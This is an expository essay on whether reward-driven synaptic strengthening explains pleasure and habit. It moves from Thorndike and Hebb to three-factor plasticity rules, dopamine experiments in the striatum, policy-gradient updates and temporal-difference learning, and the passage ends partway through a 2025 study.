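# Pleasure, Reinforcement and the Strengthening of Synapses: What a Single Reward Signal Can and Cannot Explain

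## The account and the four claims inside it

A common explanation of pleasure treats it as part of how brains learn. When something turns out well, the neural pathways that led to it grow stronger, which makes the same behaviour more likely next time. With enough repetition, the behaviour becomes a habit. On this view, pleasure is either the strengthening itself or the signal that causes it. The idea has roots in the animal psychology of the early twentieth century and the brain theory of the 1940s. It is closely related to reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, guided by a number called reward.

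A three-year-old opens a kitchen drawer, finds sweets and eats one. The next day she returns to the drawer, and by the end of the week she heads for it whenever she comes into the kitchen. According to the strengthening account, some of her neurons responded to the sight of the drawer and others drove her arm. When the sweet arrived, the connections between the two groups grew stronger, so the sight of the drawer now triggers the arm movement a little more readily. Each further sweet adds to the effect. In this account, "pleasure" is our word for what happened in her when the sweet arrived.

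A rival explanation is that she remembers where the sweets are and wants one. The two explanations predict different behavior. If she is acting on a remembered fact, she can stop reaching as soon as she learns that the drawer is empty, whereas a strengthened path from the sight of the drawer to her arm would keep making her reach for a while.

### From satisfaction to synapses

The American psychologist Edward Thorndike gave the first half of the account its classic form in *Animal Intelligence* (1911) and called it the law of effect. When an animal makes several responses to the same situation, those "accompanied or closely followed by satisfaction to the animal" become more firmly connected with the situation, other things being equal, and are more likely to occur when it returns. Responses followed by discomfort become less firmly connected with it. The greater the satisfaction or discomfort,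 the greater the change.

Thorndike defined "satisfaction" by what an animal does, so that the word would not simply mean pleasure. In his definition, a satisfying state of affairs is one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often works to reach or keep. An observer can apply that test to a cat without any opinion on what the cat feels. The law that animals repeat what satisfies them is not circular under this definition, because the test concerns what the cat does about the food, while the law predicts whether the cat becomes more likely to repeat the button-press that came before it. A satisfying state also need not be good for the animal. Thorndike counted overeating and alcoholic intoxication among the most potent human satisfiers.

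One of the "other things" that have to be equal is how soon the outcome comes. Thorndike imagined four boxes in which turning a button opened the door after one, five, fifty or five hundred seconds. He expected a cat to form the habit fastest in the first and almost certainly never in the last. The response also has to stand out from whatever else the animal is doing. A cat that nudges the button with its nose while busy clawing at a gap learns less from its escape.

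The computer scientist Marvin Minsky developed this into a larger objection in *Learning and pleasure*. In his example, a child named Carol manages to fill a pail with a spoon after several other attempts. Saying that her brain reinforces the successful reaction does not specify which reaction that was. She was also wearing a particular pair of shoes, the weather was cloudy or clear, and she may have been frowning. Something has to keep her from concluding that frowning helps. Minsky argued that her brain has to construct descriptions of "the problem" and "the action" before it can connect them, and that how much she learns depends on how good those descriptions are. This does not refute the law of effect, but it means the law explains less of learning than Thorndike hoped.

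Under Thorndike's second law, the law of exercise, repeating a response in a situation is enough to strengthen the connection between them. A response that brings little or no satisfaction can become more firmly connected than a satisfying one if the animal makes it often enough. So the theory that gave the strengthening account its best-known principle also allowed behaviour to become fixed without any good outcome.

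"Strengthening" has more than one meaning. *Variability, stability, and the law of effect* (2026) treats the principle as foundational to behavioural science and separates two effects that it can hide: rewarded behaviour becomes more frequent and, on weaker evidence, less variable. The child might open the drawer more often, or she might start opening it the same way every time.

In Thorndike's theory, the animal learns only a bond between a situation and a response. The psychologist Eliot Hearst explains that the effect of the response acts as a catalyst, stamping such bonds in or out. The animal comes to feel like making the response, but it does not learn to expect anything or to link the situation with an idea of satisfaction. So the child at the drawer need not be thinking of sweets.

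Thorndike also guessed that the strength of a bond is a condition of the synapse, the junction where one neuron passes its signal to the next. He could not tell which condition, but his suggestions included closer contact and lower electrical resistance. He hypothesised that each neuron maintains the synapses that favour its own life processes and weakens those that hinder them. An animal would therefore learn what suits its neurons at the time, whether or not it suits the animal. He explained morphine addiction this way.

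In *The Organization of Behavior*, the Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb (1949) proposed a different rule. He assumed that when the axon, or output fibre, of cell A is close enough to excite cell B, and A repeatedly or persistently helps make B fire, some growth or metabolic change in one or both cells makes A more effective at firing B. He thought the axon most likely thickens where it touches B, enlarging the area of contact, though he said his theory did not depend on that detail. Neuroscientists now call this kind of strengthening Hebbian plasticity.

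Hebb's postulate does not mention reward or pleasure. If cell A keeps helping to fire cell B, the connection between them strengthens, whether the animal was rewarded or punished. Hebb wanted the rule to explain perception, specifically how cells that respond together to a repeated sight come to form a lasting group. He called the general idea an old one. Brown (2020), in *Donald O. Hebb and the Organization of Behavior*, found Hebb's own first version of it in his master's thesis. In that version, which also leaves out reward, an excited neuron sends more of its discharge to active neurons and less to inactive ones.

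Hebb had a theory of pleasure, but he kept it apart from the postulate. According to Brown, the 1946 draft of the book contained only the first seven chapters, including the one on cell groups that contains the postulate. Brown reports that Hebb added the chapters on motivation and emotion after he moved to McGill University in the autumn of 1947. In one of these, Hebb described pleasure as "a directed growth or development in cerebral organization", which lasts only while the organizing is still under way. His evidence was everyday experience. A detective story that kept a reader awake yesterday is dull today, and a dissonance in music is harsh at first, becomes pleasant as it grows familiar, and ends up boring.

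A defender of the strengthening account can explain why the tenth hearing gives the least pleasure even though it follows the most-used path. If pleasure accompanies an increase in a path's strength, rather than the strength itself, a path already used ten times has little strength left to gain. This is a fair reply to the apparent objection, and it brings the account closer to Hebb's. The two still differ because Hebb's growth doesn't require an action that an outcome then strengthens, so it can occur in someone who is just sitting and listening.

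The familiar account therefore combines Thorndike's idea that outcomes select which connections change with Hebb's idea that a connection changes when the cells on both sides of it are active together. Thorndike had already placed learning in the synapse, but neither man's theory contained the combination. An early machine came close to it. Minsky's 1954 doctoral dissertation described, under the name of reinforcement calculators, a device he had built from parts meant to resemble modifiable synapses. Neuroscientists now speak of a three-factor rule, in which the joint activity of two neurons marks their synapse for change and a third signal, such as the brain chemical dopamine, determines whether and in which direction it changes.

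### What reinforcement learning means by reward

Reinforcement learning applies Thorndike's idea of trial and error to an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, instead of an animal. At each step the agent has some information about its situation, called the state. It takes an action, and the environment returns a new state and a reward. The reward is a scalar, meaning a single number. For example, the designer of a chess-playing agent might set the reward to 1 for a win and 0 for everything else.

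The agent's policy is the rule by which it selects actions. In the definition that the computer scientist Andrew Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, uses, it is a function that assigns a probability to each possible action in each state. The agent adjusts its policy with experience so as to increase its return, which is most often a discounted sum of the rewards to come:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

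Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The value of a state is the return the agent predicts from that state.

In the child's case, suppose opening the drawer gives a reward of 10, walking gives none, and γ is 0.9. Standing in front of the drawer has a value of 10. Standing in the hall, one step further back, has a value of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, even though the child is never rewarded there. An agent that chooses by value would walk from the hall to the kitchen, whereas one that looked only at the next reward would have no reason to, since that step brings no reward.

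The words "reward" and "pleasure" are easy to read too much into. In reinforcement learning, "reward" means only the number. In neuroscience, it usually means an outcome that an animal will work for, in this case the sweet. Neither sense includes a feeling. In a 1948 report, Alan Turing sketched a machine with what he called a pleasure-pain system. When the machine had no settled action, it made a random entry, which a "pain" stimulus cancelled and a "pleasure" stimulus made permanent. "Pleasure" in this machine is an instruction to keep an entry, and using the same word for the child does not settle whether anything more happens there.

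Reinforcement is a change that makes behaviour more likely to recur because of what followed it. A bystander could measure it by counting trips to the drawer. Pleasure is a feeling, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pleasure* (2005) includes in it all joy, liking and enjoyment, down to the background cheerfulness of someone in a good mood. People are sometimes in a good mood for no reason they can name, or enjoy a sunset they did nothing to bring about, and it is not clear which action reinforcement would strengthen in such cases. Motivation is the pull towards the drawer before it opens, and it can be strong in a smoker who no longer expects to enjoy the cigarette.

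### Four claims

The strengthening account, as people usually tell it, runs four claims together.

1. The mechanism claim: a good outcome changes later behaviour by strengthening connections between the neurons that produced the behaviour.
2. The habit claim: habits come from repeated reinforcement. A habit is behaviour that a situation triggers and that persists even when its outcome is no longer wanted, as when the child goes on opening the drawer after she has lost her taste for sweets.
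3. The identity claim: pleasure is reinforcement, or is the signal that drives it.
4. The scalar claim: one scalar reward captures what drives behaviour, so that sweetness, curiosity and the fear of being caught differ only in how much they add to a total or take from it.

Only the first of these claims mentions connections between neurons. If the habit claim mentioned them too, it would include the mechanism claim, and nobody could test the two separately. Each claim needs its own test. A laboratory that showed dopamine strengthening a synapse would have good evidence for the first claim, but that result alone would be no evidence about whether the animal enjoyed anything. Some cases, most of them invented, show how each claim can be true while the other three are false.

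The mechanism claim could be true of a rat for which the other three claims are false. In this rat, food strengthens connections, and those connections record where food lies. The rat consults the record afresh each time, so it stops going as soon as the food turns bad. Its only habits, such as sleeping on one side of the cage, come from repetition alone, as under the law of exercise. Its pleasure arises in a separate circuit that a surgeon could remove without affecting learning. And no amount of food will make it accept the slightest extra risk from a cat, whereas if one number combined danger and food, a large enough meal would outweigh a small enough risk.

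A real machine illustrates the habit claim. In the early 1960s the British researcher Donald Michie described a noughts-and-crosses player made of matchboxes, one for each position in the game, with a different colour of bead for each possible move. The operator drew a bead at random to choose the move and, when the game was over, added beads to the boxes used or took some away, depending on the result. Winning moves became fixed. If Michie had later wanted the machine to lose, it would have kept winning until enough games had emptied the full boxes, which is close to the definition of a habit. Yet the machine has no neurons to connect and presumably feels no pleasure. The scalar claim does hold for it, since only the result of the game determines how the beads change. That claim would fail too if a referee forbade any move that could lose, however many beads favoured it. No fixed penalty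 in beads could replace the referee, because the beads favouring a move can accumulate without limit.

The identity claim can be true while the other three are false, in an animal whose pleasure is the signal that teaches it. The signal would work by storing a record inside single cells, without changing the connections between them. The animal's habits would again come from repetition, and, like the rat, it would refuse all trades between food and danger.

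An old-fashioned chess program is almost a case where only the scalar claim holds. Its programmers write a formula that gives any position a score, and the program searches ahead for the move that secures the highest score. It chooses every move by a single number and never learns. A hypothetical insect might choose its actions the same way, using an inborn formula to rank them, and also enjoy nectar. Its fixed routines would owe nothing to reinforcement, its synapses would never grow stronger, and it would learn nothing from its enjoyment.

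## How reward changes a synapse

To test the mechanism claim, neuroscientists need a rule exact enough to predict which synapses will change, in which direction and by how much. Hebb put his postulate in words. Its simplest mathematical form is

Δw = η · x · y

Here w is the weight, or strength, of a synapse, and Δw is the change in w. The activity of the sending neuron is x, and that of the receiving neuron is y. The learning rate, η (eta), is a small number that scales each change in weight. Experimenters measure w as the voltage change that one incoming signal causes in the receiving neuron, or as the volume of the spine, the tiny bulge on the receiving neuron where the signal arrives.

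Suppose the child in the kitchen sees the drawer, which sets x to 1, and reaches for it, which sets y to 1. If η is 0.1, each such reach adds 0.1 to the weight. If either neuron is silent, x or y is 0 and the weight does not change.

Like Hebb's postulate, the formula leaves out the outcome. If the child finds a mousetrap in the drawer instead of sweets, the weight still rises by 0.1, so the rule alone cannot be a theory of reward.

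It also lets the weight grow without limit. A stronger synapse makes the receiving neuron more active, which makes the next increase larger. In the simplest case, where x is 1 and y equals w times x, the weight grows by 10% at every repetition, so a weight that starts at 1 passes 100 within fifty repetitions. In 1982 the Finnish computer scientist Erkki Oja proposed a corrected rule, Δw = η · y · (x − y · w). The subtracted term increases with the weight, so in this example the weight settles at 1 however often the child reaches. Oja's rule prevents the runaway growth but does not solve the mousetrap problem.

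### From spike timing to a third factor

Neurons signal with spikes, electrical pulses that last a few milliseconds at most. Hebb described cell A as helping to make cell B fire, which implies that A fires first. This order matters in spike-timing-dependent plasticity, in which a synapse typically strengthens when the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one and weakens when the receiving neuron fires first. Brzosko, Schultz and Paulsen produced both effects in *Retroactive modulation of spike timing-dependent plasticity by dopamine*. Synapses strengthened when the sending neuron fired 10 milliseconds before the receiving one, and weakened when it fired 20 milliseconds after.

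Taking timing into account makes the rule more selective, because only an input that arrives before a spike can have helped to cause it. But the rule's timing window lasts milliseconds, and the sweet arrives a second or more after the reach. The rule also still has no term for the sweet.

Dopamine can strengthen a synapse even when the spikes come in the wrong order. When Brzosko and colleagues left the tissue's own dopamine free to act, a synapse strengthened even though the receiving neuron had fired 10 milliseconds before the sending one. *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales* (Gerstner, Lehmann and colleagues, 2018) reports that Brzosko's group also added dopamine after a pairing in the wrong order, which normally weakens these hippocampal synapses. The synapses strengthened if the dopamine arrived up to a minute later, but not after half an hour. For that minute,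 something at the synapse must have marked it as recently active.

Theorists had proposed such a mark long before. Gerstner and colleagues trace the idea to the 1960s and credit Barto with the first use of the words "three factors". In a three-factor rule, the mark is an eligibility trace, e, which fades, usually exponentially: after t seconds a trace that started at 1 has shrunk to exp(−t/τ), where τ (tau) is its time constant. If a modulating signal M arrives while some of the trace is left, the weight changes by

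Δw = η · M · e

With η = 0.1 and τ = 1 second, the trace falls to 0.37 one second after the joint activity, so a signal of +1 arriving then raises the weight by about 0.037. After three seconds the trace is down to 0.05, and the same signal raises the weight by about 0.005. A signal of −1, as in the mousetrap example, lowers the weight by the same amounts. If M is zero, the weight stays the same however often the child reaches.

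In theories of reward learning, the third factor, M, is roughly the reward received minus the reward expected, and dopamine is the leading candidate for carrying this signal. Gerstner and colleagues suggest that surprise could also trigger the third factor. They give the example of a baby who happens to grab a toy hanging over his cradle. He gets no food, but the toy is new and he can turn it and chew it.

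The chemical that carries the signal also varies across the brain. Gerstner and colleagues review an experiment on slices of visual and frontal cortex. Pairing in the right order left a trace that lasted five to ten seconds, which noradrenaline converted into strengthening. Pairing in the reverse order left a separate trace that lasted about three seconds, which serotonin converted into weakening. Dopamine had no effect in the visual cortex. A single M that is either positive or negative is therefore a convenient simplification, even at the level of the synapse.

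### How long the trace should last

Gerstner and colleagues use the example of another baby to explain how long the time constant has to be. The baby reaches for her bottle three times and gets it only on the third try. Suppose she reaches three, two and one seconds before the milk arrives, each reach involves different synapses, and M is +1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights rise as follows.

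| Time constant of the trace | First reach (failed) | Second reach (failed) | Third reach (succeeded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 1 second | 0.005 | 0.014 | 0.037 |
| 10 seconds | 0.074 | 0.082 | 0.090 |

The baby learns nothing if the trace is too short, and if it is too long she learns the failed reaches almost as well as the good one. Theorists therefore predicted, before there was much evidence, that traces for learning actions should last about as long as an elementary movement, between 0.2 and 2 seconds.

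Even with the best time constant in the table, the two failed reaches together gain half as much as the successful one. Anything else the baby was doing is strengthened too. Fibres that release dopamine branch widely, so M is much the same at many synapses, and only the local trace distinguishes one from another. Minsky's Carol, who frowned while she filled her pail, would have strengthened the frown too. Repetition helps, provided that M turns negative after failures. Carol frowns whether she fails or succeeds, so over many attempts the frown's gains and losses tend to cancel. Repetition doesn't correct for an act that happened to accompany one rare success.

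Long delays are harder to deal with. The simulations in *Distinct dopaminergic spike-timing-dependent plasticity rules are suited to different functional roles* (Sosis and Rubin, 2025) assume that the cortex keeps the neurons for the chosen action partly active until the reward comes, because otherwise almost no trace would remain after a long delay. An animal can also shorten the gap by learning that an earlier event, such as the rattle of the drawer, predicts the sweet, if the rattle then comes to trigger dopamine itself.

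A third factor does not stop runaway growth. Older models without dopamine kept weights between 0 and 1 by multiplying each increase by 1 − w and each decrease by w, so that changes shrank near the limits. Sosis and Rubin point out that this fails once M can be negative. A negative M turns a decrease into an increase, but the model still multiplies the change by w, so the increase does not shrink as the weight approaches 1. In *Local, calcium- and reward-based synaptic learning rule that enhances dendritic nonlinearities*, Khodadadi, Trpevski and colleagues (2025) simulated a single neuron in much more detail and found that its weights stayed in a realistic range only with metaplasticity, in which each change in a synapse also adjusts the conditions for the next one.

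### Evidence from the striatum

Most work on the three-factor rule in reward learning concerns the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps select actions. It receives signals from all parts of the cortex, and dopamine fibres end close to the synapses where those signals arrive. The three factors would be activity in a cortical neuron that responds to the drawer, activity in a striatal neuron that promotes reaching, and a pulse of dopamine after the sweet.

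*Neural mechanisms of reward-related motor learning* (Wickens, Reynolds and Hyland, 2003) describes experiments in which rapid electrical stimulation of the cortical input normally weakened these corticostriatal synapses. When the experimenters added brief pulses of dopamine, timed to coincide with activity on both sides of the synapse, the same stimulation strengthened them. The dopamine did what the rule requires of a third factor, but the experiments used slices of tissue and so involved no behaviour.

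Reynolds, Hyland and Wickens linked synaptic strengthening to behaviour in 2001. They let rats press a lever to stimulate their own substantia nigra, a region full of dopamine neurons, and measured how fast each rat learned to press. Later they recorded from inside striatal neurons of the same rats and measured the response to a signal from the cortex before and after similar stimulation. The stimulation strengthened the corticostriatal synapses, and a drug that blocks D1 dopamine receptors prevented this. The rats whose synapses strengthened most over the ten minutes after stimulation had also learned fastest.

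This correlation is some of the best evidence for the mechanism claim, but it is indirect. The experimenters found that rats with more changeable synapses had learned to press faster, but they did not observe synapses changing during the learning. A third difference between the rats, such as a better-placed electrode, could produce both. Rewarding stimulation also changes other parts of the brain. *The superior colliculus gates dopamine responses to conditioned stimuli* reports that responses in the superior colliculus, a visual structure in the midbrain, grew stronger when experimenters paired visual stimuli with a current that eight rats had worked for.

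The timing was also unsettled. In 2003 Wickens and colleagues cited preliminary work in which dopamine had to arrive before the cortical activity, which would have made the rule useless for learning from a reward that follows an act. Yagishita, Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues (*A critical time window for dopamine actions on the structural plasticity*, 2014) tested the timing at single spines in the nucleus accumbens, the lower part of the striatum. Next to one spine, they used light to release glutamate, the chemical that carries the signal across these synapses, then immediately made the receiving neuron fire three spikes. They repeated this pairing ten times in a second, and at various moments they used light to make dopamine fibres fire for about 0.3 seconds. They measured the spine after 15 such trials.

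Yagishita and colleagues found that dopamine enlarged the spine only if it came between 0.3 and 2 seconds after the glutamate. The spine grew most when dopamine started about 0.6 seconds after the pairing began. Dopamine given one second before the pairing, or five seconds after it began, had no effect. The window of 0.3 to 2 seconds closely matches the theorists' 0.2 to 2 seconds. Larger spines also carried stronger signals.

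In the same experiment, an enzyme called CaMKII became active only in the stimulated spine, for about as long as the window lasted, so Gerstner and colleagues consider it a possible basis for the trace, e. Another enzyme, protein kinase A, spread through the cell and seems to be part of the dopamine signal. It became active only if dopamine arrived within the window, because otherwise other enzymes broke down the molecule that switches it on.

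Yagishita and colleagues supplied all three factors themselves, so their result shows what a synapse can do, but not what it does when an animal finds food. After work on slices had given conflicting results, Fisher, Robertson and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement determines the timing dependence of corticostriatal synaptic plasticity in vivo*, came closer to natural conditions by recording in intact rats. They found that paired activity could strengthen or weaken corticostriatal synapses. *Sensory Reinforced Corticostriatal Plasticity* used a flash of light as the reinforcer, which reached the striatum through the rats' own nerve pathways at roughly the delay that behavioural learning requires. The flash made striatal neurons respond more strongly to a signal from the motor cortex. These rats were under anaesthetic, so if they felt nothing, this strengthening happened without any pleasure.

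### Repeating a pattern of neural activity

Thorndike's law concerns acts. In *Evidence for a neural law of effect*, Athalye, Santos and colleagues (2018) asked whether a pattern of neural activity would also become more frequent if dopamine followed it. They recorded from the motor cortex of mice and picked two groups of two to four neurons each. Every half-second, a computer compared the activity of the two groups and played one of seven tones. The mouse heard the lowest tone when the first group was unusually active and the second unusually quiet, and the highest tone when the pattern was reversed.

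Both patterns were equally rare at first. Only the one that produced the lowest tone led to a reward. After 1.5 seconds, a two-second train of light pulses activated dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area, another cluster of these neurons in the midbrain. In ten mice, those neurons carried a light-sensitive protein. Six control mice got the same light but lacked the protein, so the light could not make their dopamine neurons fire.

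Over four daily sessions, the ten mice produced the rewarded pattern more and more often, while the controls did not change. The neurons in the two groups also began to vary together in ways that made the pattern easier to reach, while other neurons recorded at the same time did not. Only five of the ten mice came to prefer the rewarded pattern to its opposite in both of the last two sessions, though the other five, as a group, also produced it more often.

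Athalye and colleagues present this as causal evidence for a neural law of effect, and it is, for the pattern as a whole. But they did not measure any synapses. They stimulated dopamine neurons on the opposite side of the brain from the recordings, and doubt that dopamine acted directly on the motor cortex. They think the relevant changes probably happened in a wider network that includes the striatum. They found no overt movement that the mice had learned to repeat, though they could not rule out very slight ones. The tones also complicate the interpretation, because a mouse that had learned that the low tone was worth having might have been steering towards it. The experiment did not measure what the mice felt, although the press release from Columbia University quotes one of the experimenters, Rui Costa, on the "feeling of reward".

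### Opposite rules in two pathways

In the striatum, strengthening a synapse makes an action more likely only if the receiving neuron promotes actions. Neurons of the direct pathway do so. They carry D1 receptors, and their synapses strengthen when dopamine rises after joint activity. Neurons of the indirect pathway, which carry D2 receptors, suppress actions, and their synapses strengthen when dopamine falls.

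*Dynamics of striatal action selection and reinforcement learning* (Lindsey, Markowitz and colleagues, 2025) showed that, on the usual picture of the striatum, strengthening indirect-pathway synapses after a bad outcome makes the action that led to it more likely, when it ought to hold that action back. Suppose the child chooses between a left drawer and a right one, and the mousetrap is in the right one. On the usual picture, when she opens the right drawer, the active neurons are direct-pathway neurons that promote opening it and indirect-pathway neurons that suppress opening the left. She finds the trap and her dopamine falls. The indirect-pathway neurons were active just before the fall, so their synapses strengthen. Next time they will hold her back more strongly from the left drawer, which makes her more likely to open the right one again.

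The fall in dopamine may also correctly weaken the synapses that promote opening the right-hand drawer, but this change is often too small to compensate. In simulations, a model striatum of this kind learned a two-choice task when correct choices earned rewards, but failed when the only feedback was punishment for errors.

Lindsey and colleagues propose that once an animal has chosen an action, a further signal excites both the neurons that promote that action and the neurons that suppress it. Then the fall in dopamine strengthens the suppression of the right drawer, as it should. If d is the activity of the neurons that promote an action and i the activity of those that suppress it, the tendency to act depends on the difference d − i. In the simplest version of the model, learning changes that difference in proportion to the sum:

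Δ(d − i) ∝ M · (d + i)

Boosting d and i equally increases their sum without changing their difference, so the extra signal can direct learning without interfering with the choice. With this addition, the simulated striatum learned from punishments as well as rewards. The proposal also predicts that neurons that promote an action and neurons that suppress it are active together once the action has begun. Lindsey and colleagues found support for this in recordings from animals behaving spontaneously.

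Both pathways seem to matter in living animals. In *Positive Reinforcement Mediated by Midbrain Dopamine Neurons*, rats worked to have light activate their dopamine neurons, and they worked less when drugs blocked either D1 or D2 receptors in the nucleus accumbens. The drugs might have reduced the rats' willingness to work rather than their learning, so this does not show that both kinds of synapse changed. Still, the claim that reward works by strengthening synapses needs rewording, because a good outcome can make an action more likely by weakening the synapses that suppress it, and a bad outcome can make an action less likely by strengthening them.

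Models can test more easily than experiments whether changes at these synapses would be enough to improve an animal's choices. Bahuguna, Verstynen and Rubin (2025), in *How cortico-basal ganglia-thalamic subnetworks can shift decision policies to increase reward rate*, built 300 simulated circuits with realistic firing rates and allowed only the corticostriatal synapses to change. The circuits chose between an option that always gave a reward and one that never did. They began at chance and reached about 90% correct within 15 trials, so in principle these changes are enough for a very simple task. A single rule may not be enough for harder tasks. Sosis and Rubin tested three versions of the three-factor rule, and none succeeded both at choosing actions and at estimating how much reward to expect.

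### The same form of update in artificial networks

Engineers who train artificial neural networks by reward often use an update that looks much like a three-factor rule. The computer scientist Ronald Williams published the classic version, REINFORCE, in 1992. It is a policy-gradient method, which means that it adjusts the policy directly, in the direction that increases expected reward. In a common modern form, each weight changes by

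Δw = η · A · ∂ log π(a | s) / ∂w

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gave to the action taken, a, in state s. The advantage, A, is how much better the outcome was than expected. The last term is the gradient of the log-probability, which measures how much a slight increase in this weight would have raised it. When a larger weight would have made the action more likely, the weight goes up if the outcome was better than expected and down if it was worse.

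The logarithm lets the agent estimate the gradient of expected reward from the actions it takes. If R(a) is the reward for an action, the expected reward is the sum of π(a)R(a) over all the actions. Its gradient is the sum of R(a) times the gradient of π(a), which equals the sum of π(a) · R(a) · ∂ log π(a)/∂w. This is an average over the agent's own actions, so the agent can estimate it by acting and observing the rewards. Without the logarithm, common actions would get extra reinforcement merely because the agent takes them more often.

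For a single artificial neuron the likeness to a synapse is very close. Let the neuron fire with a probability p that rises with w · x along the standard S-shaped curve, and let y be 1 if it fires and 0 if it does not. The gradient then works out as (y − p) · x, and the update becomes

Δw = η · A · (y − p) · x

This product has a factor for the sending neuron (x), one for the receiving neuron (y − p) and one for the outcome (A). A corresponds to M, and (y − p) · x corresponds to the eligibility trace. Gerstner and colleagues make the same comparison for synapses that run from neurons representing a state to neurons that start an action. Their general form does not specify how the trace depends on the receiving neuron, so it allows y − p.

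Subtracting p keeps the weight from rising on average when firing has no effect on the reward. Suppose x is 1, p is 0.2 and η is 0.1, and a signal of +1 arrives whether or not the neuron fires. The weight rises by 0.08 when the neuron fires and falls by 0.02 when it stays silent, which happens four times as often, so the changes cancel on average. With a trace of x · y instead, the weight would rise by 0.1 every time the neuron fired and never fall. A cat that got fish every few seconds regardless of what it did would then strengthen whatever behavior it happened to produce.

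The likeness weakens in a network with several layers. If a second neuron sits between the input and the neuron that chooses the action, and connects to the latter with weight v, the gradient for the first weight includes v, the strength of a different synapse. With many neurons and layers, the gradient depends on all the later weights through which the first one can affect the action. Computers calculate these gradients by backpropagation, which passes the errors at the output backwards through the network layer by layer. A program can do this easily because it has all the weights in memory. A synapse in the brain has access to the activity of its own two neurons and to chemicals in the surrounding fluid, but not to the strengths of synapses elsewhere.

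Dopamine broadcast to many neurons at once cannot supply the missing information. Gerstner and colleagues note that ordinary backpropagation would need a separate third factor for every neuron and a finely tuned feedback circuit to deliver it. Theorists have found simpler substitutes. In some models, the feedback connections have fixed random strengths, and the network still learns in a way similar to backpropagation. In others, an attention signal acts as a fourth factor and selects the neurons that should change.

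A network can also learn from the broadcast alone if every neuron fires partly at random and applies the single-neuron rule above, with its own firing as the action. Each update is then fully local, and on average it still increases reward. Learning is slower, though, because the broadcast reflects what all the neurons did, which makes any single neuron's contribution hard to detect, and harder as the network grows.

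Artificial networks also don't need a fading trace. A program can store a record of every step and, when a game ends, apply the update at full strength to a move made an hour earlier. In the spines that Yagishita and colleagues studied, dopamine had an effect only if it arrived within about two seconds of the synapse's activity.

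## What the dopamine signal teaches

On the usual theory, the third factor M is roughly the reward received minus the reward expected. But a sign of the reward often comes first, as when the child hears the drawer rattle a second before she sees a sweet. A theory of dopamine has to specify what counts as an error when only the sign has arrived.

Temporal-difference learning, a method from reinforcement learning, does this by comparing predictions at two successive moments:

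δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The agent was in state s and is now in state s′. V(s) is the value it predicted in the first state, r is the reward it received on the way, and γV(s′) is the value it predicts now, discounted by one step. The result, δ (delta), is the temporal-difference error, a reward prediction error that counts newly predicted reward as well as reward in hand. The agent then corrects its earlier prediction by a fraction of the error, set by the learning rate α (alpha):

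V(s) ← V(s) + α · δ

Suppose a bell rings at unpredictable moments and a sweet worth 1 always follows it. Let α be 0.5 and γ be 1, and let every value start at 0. Because the bell is unpredictable, we can simplify the sums by keeping the value of the state before it at 0.

| Trial | Value of the bell when it rings | Error at the bell | Error at the sweet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
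| 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

On the first trial the bell predicts nothing, so the error at the sweet is 1 and the value of the bell rises by half of that, to 0.5. On the second trial the bell itself produces a positive error of 0.5, and the error at the sweet falls to 0.5. After the third trial the bell has a value of 0.875. If the sweet then fails to arrive, the error is 0 − 0.875 = −0.875.

Because the error includes newly predicted reward, a prediction can cause learning before any reward comes. Suppose the bell is already worth 1 and footsteps start to precede it. When the bell rings, the error is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, and the footsteps gain a value of 0.5 before the sweet appears. An older model by the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner can't do this because it corrects only one prediction per trial. If dopamine signals δ, each event in a long sequence can change the value of the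 one just before it, even though synaptic traces fade within seconds.

### The recordings and a causal test

Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague linked temporal-difference errors to the brain in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997) by comparing them with recordings from monkeys' dopamine neurons. An unannounced drop of juice made the neurons fire in a burst. Once a monkey had learned that a cue preceded the juice, the neurons fired in a burst at the cue and no longer did so at the juice. When the juice failed to come, firing fell below its usual rate at about the time the juice was due. The table above shows the same pattern, including the negative error for the missing sweet. The match is imperfect, because dips in firing tend to be weaker than bursts for errors of the same size. The usual explanation is that a neuron that already fires slowly has little room to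 slow down.

Recording the dopamine signal cannot show that it causes learning. Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues tested whether it does in *A causal link between prediction errors, dopamine neurons and learning* (2013), using an effect called blocking. A rat first learns that one cue predicts sugar water. The experimenter then presents a second cue together with the first and gives the same sugar water. The rat learns little about the second cue, although its neurons respond to the cue and a reward follows. This is hard to reconcile with the simplest strengthening account, on which any pathway active shortly before a reward should grow stronger. Prediction-error theory can explain it, because the first cue already predicts the sugar water and so there is no error to learn from.

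Steinberg and colleagues supplied the missing prediction error by using light to activate rats' dopamine neurons when the sugar arrived during the trials with both cues. When they later presented the second cue alone, without light, these rats looked for sugar more than control rats did. Starkweather and Uchida (2020), in *Dopamine signals as temporal difference errors*, review several experiments with light that support the same conclusion.

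The light might instead have made the sugar seem better than usual. Dopamine would then have changed the reward's value, and the rat would have learned from the ordinary surprise this caused, without dopamine itself serving as the prediction error. Piquet, Tensaouti and Parkes (2025), in *Dopamine and learning*, discuss a newer study that separates the two possibilities and supports the prediction-error explanation.

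### A circuit that subtracts

In 2017, after two decades of research, even supporters of the theory did not know how dopamine neurons arrive at the reward prediction error (Watabe-Uchida, Eshel and Uchida, *Neural circuitry of reward prediction error*). Food and water make this hard to study because they trigger learning throughout the brain. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (Campbell, Ra and colleagues, 2025), a preprint from Naoshige Uchida's laboratory at Harvard, therefore reports experiments done without rewards.

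In one experiment, mice smelled one of two odours on each trial. After the first odour, on 75% of trials, light activated dopamine fibres in the lateral nucleus accumbens, part of the lower striatum. The light was set to release about as much dopamine as a small drop of water would. Nothing followed the second odour. Over days of training, five mice developed all the signs of a prediction error. Dopamine rose at the first odour, dipped when the light did not come, and rose less when the odour predicted the light than when the light was unexpected. Three control mice without the light-sensitive protein showed none of these signs.

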